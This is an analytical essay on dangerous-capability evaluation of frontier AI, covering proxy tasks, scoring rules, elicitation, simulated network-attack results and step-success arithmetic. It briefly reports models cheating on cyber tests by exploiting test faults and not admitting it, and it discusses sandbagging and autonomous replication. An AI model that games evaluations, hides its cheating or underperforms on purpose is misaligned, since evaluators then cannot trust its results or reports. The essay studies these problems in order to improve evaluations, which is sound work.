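When the UK AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, it claimed that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but not that a model that can do them all could. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself successfully, and adds that it would not show that the model would try. This caution is sensible, because RepliBench tests the components separately and nobody has tested whether an agent can combine them. But a model that fails some of the tasks could still replicate if it found a route that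 the tree leaves out.

### What the method takes for granted

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list seven assumptions behind the usual way developers seek warning about future models, and consider whether anyone could justify each one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Under the usual procedure, developers first imagine how a future model could cause harm. They then choose precursors that should appear before the dangerous ability, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the current model to do the tasks. If the model succeeds, the developers stop development or release until they have taken precautions.

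| Assumption | What has to be true | Could anyone justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Evaluators have thought of every relevant way the next models could cause harm | Perhaps later for misuse by people, but not for AI acting on its own |
| Valid proxy tasks | A model that fails the test really lacks the precursor | Perhaps for misuse, unclear for AI acting on its own |
| Necessary precursors | The dangerous ability cannot develop without them | Not rigorously at present |
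| Adequate elicitation | Testers bring out what the model can do | Perhaps for misuse, unclear for AI acting on its own |
| A wide enough gap | Testers find the precursor before the dangerous ability appears | Not robustly |
| Tracking of inputs | Evaluators know about every relevant change in computing power, data and methods | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Accurate forecasts | Predictions from today's tests hold for later models | Not yet, because there is no track record |

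A proxy task can give the wrong result if it requires a skill that the capability itself doesn't. Suppose an assessor tests data analysis for the social science study by asking the model to operate a particular statistics program. A model that can't use the program will fail the test, even if it can analyse the data well by writing its own code.

The table separates misuse from AI acting on its own because evaluators have to meet a different standard for each. To rule out misuse, they only have to be better than attackers at finding out what a model can do, and they can gain an advantage by, for instance, testing a version without safety training. Outdoing a well-funded state is hard, but evaluators at least know whose abilities they have to exceed. If the worry is what the model might do by itself, they have to find the unknown limit of its abilities.

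Elicitation can make a very large difference to test results. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They add that a model that narrowly fails at every component may still learn what it is missing from instructions and examples in its prompt.

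### Three ways to get no warning

Testers can miss a warning because the gap between precursor and target is shorter than they expected. Suppose a developer tests its models after each fourfold increase in the computing power used for training, at 2, 8 and 32 units. The precursor appears at 10 units and the target at 30. The test at 8 finds neither, and the test at 32 finds both. If the target had appeared at 50 instead, the test at 32 would have found only the precursor. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a better training method or harness may also close the gap, even with no increase in computing power.

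The target capability can also appear without the precursor. Lenski and colleagues saw something close to this in their digital organisms, where none of the simpler operations reliably indicated that the most complex one was about to appear. Barnett and Thiergart worry that AI systems may similarly surprise evaluators by finding ways to do harm that no human would use and that don't need the skills evaluators are monitoring.

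In the remaining case, the precursor and the target appear together because both depend on something else. An agent that loses track of its work after an hour can neither manage a week-long survey nor finish the whole study. If its developer fixes that weakness, it may gain both abilities at the same time. Testing more often would help if the precursor appeared shortly before the target, but it doesn't help when they appear together. Researchers can study whether precursors come first by testing models at many points during training.

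### The defenders' reply

People who favour this kind of testing don't usually claim that it is conclusive. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, but easier to evaluate than the risk itself. Companies and regulators have to base decisions on something, and waiting until the whole dangerous ability works would give them no warning.

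*Safety Cases* (2024) also offers a partial answer on elicitation. In the standard argument it sets out, if a model fails the proxy tasks at first, evaluators fine-tune it, which means training it further on those tasks, for example on demonstrations by people. They treat it as incapable only if it still fails and they have reason to think that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities. A capable model is much less likely to fail this test by accident. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might work for known kinds of security flaw, but not for skills that no human has, because nobody can supply the examples.

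I think their best reply is that nobody has to rely on a single precursor. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from an organisation that tests AI models, has a general capability threshold, then "pre-hazard" thresholds, then thresholds for the hazardous abilities themselves. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) ties a chosen capability to a promise not to deploy or even store a model that has it without strong protections, and notes that keeping that promise probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. If three tests each miss a danger 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But the mistakes may not be independent, and if one unexpected improvement gets a model past all three thresholds between two rounds of testing, they give no more warning than one threshold would.

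*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers can already make reasonable arguments that a model is incapable of serious harm, but that these are unlikely to remain their main arguments. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to show that nobody will use that ability to do unacceptable harm. Claude Mythos Preview seems to have reached that point for writing exploits.

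Both sides want developers to run these tests, and Barnett and Thiergart want this even where nobody can justify the assumptions. But they object to treating a clean result as evidence of safety in that case, and they want regulators to halt development if a developer can't defend its assumptions. The importance of this disagreement depends on the capability. Missing a precursor of automated social science leads to a bad forecast. Missing a precursor of autonomous replication might be very hard to recover from, so the demand for justification is much more reasonable there.

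### Which assumptions an assessor can check

If any system produces sound papers while failing a component that the tree marks as necessary, the tree is wrong. Assessors can look for such systems among existing models. Proving that a component is necessary is very hard, but the longer assessors look without finding a counterexample, the more they can trust the tree, at least for models of a similar kind.

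Proxy tasks are easy to check when the real task is harmless. An assessor can have models attempt whole studies, for example, and see whether the component tests predicted which attempts would succeed. Proxy tasks for self-replication are harder to check. The UK institute says end-to-end tests in realistic security environments are difficult to build because real systems are complex, and it lists them as future work.

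Evaluators can check how well they have elicited a capability by adding effort and seeing whether the score keeps rising. The AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026 that raising the limit on the computing power agents could use during a test changed both their measured capability and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it understates what the model can do. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of the model's limit, although a new harness could still raise it.

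Assessors can measure the gap between a precursor and its target once both have appeared, and they can score old forecasts against what happened. But these records take time to build, and Barnett and Thiergart fear that there may not be many generations of models before one is dangerous. The assumption that the tree covers every route is the hardest to check, because nobody can design a test for a route that nobody has thought of. An assessor can publish the tree, where that is safe, and ask people with different expertise to find missing branches.

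## Measuring a capability before it works

Once an assessor has tasks that test each component, they have to choose how to score attempts. When a capability does not work yet, that choice can determine whether the results show steady growth or only zeros.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues used "emergent" to describe jumps in performance on tasks where models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better.

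Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps in measured ability usually came from the researchers' choice of score. Many of the tasks gave credit only for a perfect answer. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, scores often rose gradually instead.

Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰, which is about 11% when *p* is 80% and about 60% when *p* is 95%. The same gain in per-token accuracy adds more perfect answers when accuracy is already high. Going from 80% to 85% adds 9 percentage points, while going from 90% to 95% adds 25. A model that gets only half its tokens right gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand questions, so it will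 probably score zero on a test with a hundred questions.

The three-digit addition results from early language models fit this pattern. If every answer had four digits and all digits were equally hard, the three models' scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of digits right. For each tenfold increase in model size, the share of correct sums grew three times as fast between the second and third models as between the first and second, while the implied share of correct digits grew more slowly. This estimate suggests that the ability did not appear suddenly, but nobody measured the digit scores, and one mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong.

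Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. They doubted that it explained everything, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where an answer is a single letter. This objection is weaker than it looks because multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. A model gets a question right only when the correct option becomes its most likely one.

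Other jumps are harder to attribute to the choice of score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their average prediction error in training instead of by their size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used continuous scores. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Havlík thinks that disputes over scores and error thresholds miss the main point, which he takes to be how simple units inside the network come to work together. He may be right about the cause, but this doesn't help an assessor choose a score when they have only test results.

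Schaeffer's reply has held up well as a warning. Anyone who sees a jump in an all-or-nothing score should check a finer score before concluding that the skill itself jumped. Wei's claim still holds in a narrower form, since some jumps remain under finer scores. Even where the underlying skill grows smoothly, a jump in perfect results can matter a great deal to users, such as the company whose agent has to move its records.

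### Scores for a model that almost never succeeds

The usual alternative to pass-or-fail scoring is *partial credit*, a score for the steps a model completes in a task it does not finish. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test had 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working exploit. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious milestone, while the best models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average (CAISI, 2026). It still scored 32% for progress along the way, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest model with publicly available parameters.

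The zero alone would have suggested that Kimi K3 had no ability of this kind. But 32% does not mean that the model is a third of the way to full capability, because test designers choose the milestones and their weights, and the last milestone may be harder than all the others combined.

An assessor can also let the model try a task many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds, as RepliBench did with ten attempts. This reveals a rare ability early, but it hides how unreliable the ability is and assumes someone can pick out a successful attempt.

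That second problem turned up in a large experiment by AISI researchers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly within a run. On most tasks, the researchers credited a run if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks where they tried this. The fall was largest on a medical benchmark, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, which a patient would then have received. To separate tasks a model could really do from lucky guesses, the researchers required success in at least two of five separate runs.

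Researchers can also measure whether a model succeeds with hints. If a model can't design a social science study, a researcher can supply the design and see whether the model can do the analysis. The number of hints it needs may fall for a long time before it succeeds without any. However, a hint may contain the hard part of the task. Someone who knows the solution easily reveals more than they intended, and just telling the model which of several approaches works can save most of the effort.

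For the most fine-grained of these scores, the assessor shows the model a correct answer and records the probability it gave to each token, so the model doesn't have to attempt the task. A common summary is *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. Lower perplexity is better. It is 1.25 for a model that gives every correct token a probability of 80%, and about 1.05 at 95%. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, because it gives continuous readings before ordinary benchmarks become usable.

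Perplexity also has weaknesses. A model may give the assessor's text a low probability because it would have worded the same right answer differently. A wrong answer may also become more likely along with the right one. If the right option rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong one rises from 15% to 50%, the model still chooses the wrong one. Because the assessor supplies the correct text up to each token, the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. A long task with many possible routes may have no single correct text, so assessors usually count steps instead.

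### Results on a 32-step test

AISI counts the steps a model completes in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens.

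AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish and did so in three of ten runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished in six of ten.

| Model | Results published | Finished runs | Average steps per run |
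|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's figure in AISI's original evaluation as 2 of 10, but AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. The newest results are in CAISI's Kimi K3 evaluation, updated in August. By then, four closed models (whose developers keep the parameters private) had finished the test, the two most reliable in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

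An average can hide large differences between runs. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged about 22 steps over ten runs, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, but roughly four fifths of that lead came from the three runs that it finished, at 32 steps each. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, so someone who saw only the averages might have wrongly concluded that a typical run now got six steps further. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 have almost the same average, but Kimi K3 has finished at least once and Opus 4.6 never has. It is therefore better to publish the result of every run than to publish only the average.

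Ten runs is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty, so Opus 4.6's ten failures don't show that it can't finish. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference as large as three successes against six would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The later version's results on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence that it improved. It finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

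Telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence takes about forty runs of each model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a cost of about $85 for a full run with Opus 4.6 at advertised prices, so forty runs would cost about $3,400. Newer models may cost more, but this is a modest price for a government institute to find out whether a dangerous ability has doubled.

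Step counts also don't show why a model stopped. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as the eleventh, where it stalled. AISI points out that a stall may mean the model lacks the security skill for that step, or that it can't keep a long plan going. A developer would fix these two problems in different ways. An assessor could tell them apart by starting fresh runs at the point where the model stalled. If the model completes the step when it has no long history to manage, it probably has the skill that the step requires.

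A score of zero on the later steps of a chain often means only that the model was never tested on them. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. But AISI noted that the model got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary computer networks, so the failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

### Elicitation as supplying the missing part

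A model can also stall because the testers' set-up lacks something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. A component can be missing from either, and testers can often supply it without changing the model.

In the best-known example, a 2024 case that Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt success at exploiting buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71%. These are security flaws in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. The lower figure came from the original benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, and the higher one from Google's Project Naptime, which gave the model tools that human security researchers use, such as a debugger. A debugger wouldn't have helped much if the model had no knowledge of such flaws. The model probably had considerable knowledge of them but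 no way to check its guesses against a running program.

Testers who want to compare models may leave out such help on purpose. For the shorter cyber tasks it uses to measure trends, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and gives them a simple harness. It acknowledges that this understates what they can do, but accepts this so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate its trend measure. One set of tests can hardly serve both purposes, so an assessor needs a fixed set-up for comparing models and a generous one for finding out what a model can do.

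Outside feedback can also substitute for a missing component. McFadyen and colleagues gave models difficult questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert knowledge, and let them revise their answers. The models were told whether each answer was right in half of the runs and received only an acknowledgement in the rest. Revision raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points with feedback and by about 9 without it. The models could often find the right answer but couldn't tell when they had found it. The higher figure is more realistic for programming, where tests show when code fails, than for new research questions, which have no answer key.

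A harness can also supply so much of the ability that the score no longer reflects the model. If it contains a strategy written for one benchmark, almost any model may do well on that benchmark. Assessors can check for this by running a weaker model in the same harness. If the weaker model improves as much as the stronger one, the harness probably supplies most of the ability. If it hardly improves, the harness relies on something that only the stronger model has. In either case, the result applies to the model and harness together, so the assessor should record both.

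Testers can change the model as well as the harness. Researchers have restored missing circuits inside models, and fine-tuning can provide practice that the original training left out. Both methods are more useful for forecasting than for routine testing.

### Why a failed test sets no upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart hold that a model's failure on a test does not set an upper limit on its abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything the model can do. They add that a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*, if it recognises that the testers are looking for a dangerous ability.

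They are right that a failure can't prove inability, but they also deny that a failure is, by itself, strong evidence of it. Whether it is depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. If the test is thorough enough to reveal the ability 80% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 17%. If the test is careless and would reveal the ability only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to about 44%.

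Estimating that 80% is the hard part. An assessor can get some idea by trying the same methods on a model known to have the ability, preferably one that does not show it when simply asked. If the methods miss the ability in that model, they deserve little trust when used on others. But this test works only for abilities that some available model already has, so it is least helpful for abilities nobody has seen yet.

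Successes need checking too, because a model can complete a task by exploiting a fault in the test. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had examined for this kind of cheating had tried it during cyber evaluations, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models did this unprompted, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Testers who want to rely on a rare success should read the record of that run before counting it, because if a model finishes only one run in ten, a single case of cheating could account for the whole result.

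### Deciding that enough has been tried

Before increasing the testing budget, an assessor should deal with failures unrelated to the model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to separate easily fixed problems, such as poor prompts and faulty tools, from limits that a determined user could sometimes get around and from real limits of the model. It also suggests keeping a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions for testing, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

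The next step is to raise the budget and watch the score. McFadyen and colleagues plot success against the number of tokens used, and then ask how fast the curve is still rising at the limit. Their measure compares the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if this figure is below one percentage point. Suppose a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens. If it scores 40.2% with 10 million, the growth is about 0.7 points and the curve has nearly levelled off. If it scores 41%, the growth is about 3.3 points and the test stopped too soon.

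The benefit of a larger token budget differed greatly between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by about 12 points on average, though the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On a benchmark of software repairs, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets than older ones, so a limit that was more than enough for last year's model may be too low for its successor.

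The rule works best with many tasks. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues used five runs of 32 steps for each model. One extra step in one run raises the average score by about 0.6 points. If that step comes in the second half of the budget, it amounts to growth of about 2 points per tenfold increase in budget, which is enough to put a model above the threshold. Three of the five models were above it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, and the later version of Mythos Preview were not. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score.

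A flat curve near zero can be especially misleading. If the score counts only finished tasks, the curve stays flat until the first success, however much progress the model is making. Partial credit is a better guide because it shows whether the model completes more steps with a larger budget. Time limits, caps on the number of actions and poor handling of long records can also flatten a curve.

A different kind of effort may also improve a model's score when more of the same does not. On the medical benchmark, a much larger token budget added almost nothing, but letting models revise their answers raised the share of above-median runs by about 14 points. An assessor should therefore vary the tools, the number of attempts and the feedback before concluding that a model has reached its limit. Having somebody outside the original team try also helps, since people tend to repeat the approaches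 they already know. If several different approaches level off at about the same score, that is much stronger evidence of a limit than one long curve from a single approach.

How much effort an assessor should put into drawing out an ability depends on who might use it. For misuse, the Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort that realistic attackers would make, given their resources and the alternatives open to them. An assessor can therefore stop much earlier when the concern is amateurs with a public chatbot than when it is a well-funded state. When the concern is an AI system acting on its own, there is no attacker's effort to match, so the assessor needs a wider safety margin and should be slower to rule the ability out.

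AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps running an evaluation where its estimates are uncertain and stops once they are precise or stable enough. This can save a great deal of money, but even a very precise estimate from a poor harness only shows what the model does in that harness.

Even a thorough negative result goes out of date, because people often find better prompts and tools soon after a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests allowing for such improvements and treating results as valid only for a limited time. No test can show that a model is incapable of a task. It is more useful to report that this version of the model did not finish the task in forty runs of 100 million tokens with a named harness, that its step count had stopped rising, and that the test should be repeated within three months, or sooner if a better harness appears.

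## How gains in the parts become a useful whole

Component tests give an assessor a separate score for each ability. The chance of finishing the whole task is usually much lower than any of these scores. An agent that handles each part of a long job correctly 95% of the time may still fail at most jobs, and a small further gain in every part can quickly make it useful.

### The step-success formula

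The multiplication that gives the chance of a perfect ten-token answer also applies to the steps of a task. If an agent has to get all *n* steps right, and succeeds at each with the same probability *p* however the other steps went, it completes the whole task with probability

*P* = *p*ⁿ

For a task of 32 steps, a success rate of 90% per step gives a 3% chance of finishing. At 95% per step the chance is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%. An improvement that looks small when single steps are measured can therefore turn a tool that almost always fails into one that usually works.

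Halving the failure rate per step raises the chance of finishing to roughly its square root. Starting from a failure rate of 10%, three halvings raise the chance of finishing from 3% to 19%, then to 44%, then to 67%. A developer who halved the failure rate every year would see almost no improvement in the chance of finishing for a while, then a few years of rapid progress, then slower gains as it approached 100%.

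Longer tasks require a proportionally lower error rate per step. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes about 4% of 320-step tasks. To match its success rate on 32-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

### Retries and recovery

The formula assumes that one mistake ends the task, but agents can often correct mistakes. If an agent notices every failed step and can try it once more with the same chance of success, a 90% step becomes a 99% step, because both tries fail only 1% of the time. The chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%, although the agent is no better at any single try. If it notices only half of its failures, it finishes 16% of the time. Noticing mistakes is therefore a separate component. It has little use on its own, because the agent must have work to check, but it can matter more than skill at any particular step.

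Restarting the whole task helps much less. Ten separate attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, give a 29% chance that at least one succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they compared one long run with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Separate attempts helped most on benchmarks that consist only of questions, and least on those where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a computer terminal, and would lose its progress by starting over.

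Retries also help less when the same cause keeps producing the same failure. Suppose each step has a 90% success rate, and half of the failures come from something the agent doesn't know. Unlimited retries then raise the success rate per step only to 95%, and the chance of finishing to 19%. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model gave three answers in a row that meant the same thing, because the model could otherwise waste its budget repeating itself. Some steps allow no second try. An agent that corrupts a company's only copy of its records can notice the mistake immediately and still be unable to fix it.

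### A check against the 32-step range

We can compare the formula with real results from The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview finished 30% of its runs, which corresponds to a success rate of about 96.3% per step. The later version finished 60%, or about 98.4% per step. On these figures, the share of finished runs doubled when the success rate per step rose by only about two percentage points, although that rise cut the failure rate per step by more than half.

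The average number of completed steps gives a separate estimate of the success rate per step. If a run ends at the first step the agent can't get past, it completes at least *i* steps with probability *p*ⁱ, so the average is *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³². AISI reported an average of 16 steps for Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to about 95.3% per step. At that rate about one run in five should finish, but none of the ten runs did. This could be bad luck, since it would happen about 9% of the time. However, the two other models with a published average and finishing count also finished less often than the formula suggests.

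| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Expected finishes in 10 runs | Actual finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |

Together the three models should have finished about nine of their thirty runs, but they finished four. A shortfall that large would happen by chance about one time in fifty. This estimate is rough because it treats each average as exact, although each average comes from only ten runs.

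The most likely explanation is that some steps are much harder than others. An agent that always completes the first 16 steps and never completes the 17th also averages 16, but it never finishes. The position of a hard step can also change the average without changing how often the agent finishes. If an agent has an even chance of completing one step and never fails the others, it finishes half of its runs wherever that step is, but it averages 16 steps if the hard step comes first and 31.5 if it comes last.

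Where an agent's runs stop makes a great difference to a forecast. If the agent stops at a different place in every run, it probably has to improve at many things before it finishes reliably. If nearly every run stops at the same step, a single improvement may be enough. For example, an agent that always fails one step of a 32-step task, but gets each of the others right 99% of the time, never finishes. If it could always do the hard step, it would finish about 73% of its runs.

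### Failure rates on longer tasks

Many tasks have no agreed list of steps, so researchers often measure them by how long a skilled person takes. METR collects tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) showed that METR's results fit a simple rule, in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

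The rule also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For 99% reliability, the length should be about one seventieth of the 50% length. A user who needs near-certainty may therefore find an agent useless on tasks that it completes half the time in tests.

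Ord warned in a footnote that averaging over easy and hard tasks could distort the pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each hour of work on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds 81% of the time on the easy half and 1% on the hard half. That averages 41%, compared with the 25% expected if every task had a 50% chance of success per hour. The agent therefore appears to become more reliable as it works, even though its hourly failure rate on each task is constant.

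In 2026 Ord concluded that failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that the success curve cannot show this, because the same curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Running each task more than once can help distinguish these cases. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. In the example above, both chances are 41%. If the first chance is higher, the failure rate rises during a task.

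When Zhao applied this test to METR's records, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older records, the rate seemed to rise for all five of the strongest models. In the newer records, that finding disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people. The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent, and that a longer task resembles a shorter one that continues. A rising rate could mean that mistakes accumulate, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is often more than twice as hard for an agent.

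Task length also affects performance much less in some kinds of work than in others. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. An assessor who extrapolated from documents to software would badly overestimate the agents' performance on long software tasks.

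Khanal and colleagues also mention an earlier test in which GPT-4o completed customer-service tasks 61% of the time on a single attempt, and 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%. GPT-4o evidently did some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A company that can tell which tasks are which can already use such a model for the reliable ones.

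### O-ring production and weak links

Economists were studying products that depend on every part long before anyone tested AI agents. Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product requires *n* tasks, and the worker on task *i* preserves a share *q*ᵢ of the product's full value. Expected output is

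*k*ᵅ × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *n* × *B*

where *k* is the amount of capital, α sets how much extra capital adds, and *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if every task went perfectly. The important part is the multiplication in brackets. It is the step-success formula with different values for different steps.

Because the qualities multiply, an improvement in one worker is more valuable when the others are good. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four available have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If each firm hires one better and one worse worker, each has a quality of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the total is 0.90. If one firm hires both of the better workers, the total is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together and why small differences in skill can go with large differences in pay.

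The same multiplication explains why a component can be almost useless until the last one is ready. If a capability has three components and one is perfect, the whole works 1% of the time when the other two each work 10% of the time, and about 90% of the time when they each work 95% of the time. A long delay to the last component may also make the eventual change larger, because developers keep improving the others while they wait.

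Newer work uses a somewhat different rule, in which the scarcest part limits the total. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes an economy where people or machines can do each task but no task can fully replace another. In a simple version with two tasks, output is 1 ÷ (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂), where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task done. If both are 2, output is 1. If *Y*₁ becomes infinite while *Y*₂ stays at 2, the second task is a "weak link" that limits output to 2.

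Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this kind of rule to research. He supposes that machines already do half of the tasks in a field and account for a third of its spending. Making those machines infinitely productive would speed up the field by a factor of only 2.25. If infinitely productive AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people still do, the factor would be 4. If it took over half of them, the factor would be 9, and at 90% it would be 225. Most of the gain comes as AI takes over the last human tasks.

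These are upper limits for a fixed research budget, and they depend heavily on how strongly one task holds back another. Benjamin Jones sets that strength close to an estimate for the median scientific field, but the estimate came from differences among human researchers, not machines. The economy-wide results are even less certain. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. Even if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, that happens around 2060. They call their numbers preliminary and estimated past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over.

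Weak links slow down benefits more than they slow down harm. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that damage to a single link can do great harm, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could already help someone attack the financial system. An assessor should not assume that a component is harmless just because it has no commercial use yet.

### When people can fill the gap

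A person can often do the part that the AI does poorly, as the clerk does for the database agent, and may even do it better than before. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time to Kremer's multiplication. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay published by the Economic Innovation Group, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses.

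Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and overall quality is the four qualities multiplied together. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, and their combined quality rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Overall quality would then be no worse even if the machine did its task at only 42% of the worker's former quality. In this case, a quite poor component is valuable long before machines can do the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb add that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so firms may adopt machines for several tasks at once even if the machines improve smoothly.

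The effort of checking an AI's work can also produce a sudden change. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that let an AI do several steps in a row and have a person check only the last result. In the paper's example, a data scientist might let an AI analyse some data and draft the report, then review only the report.

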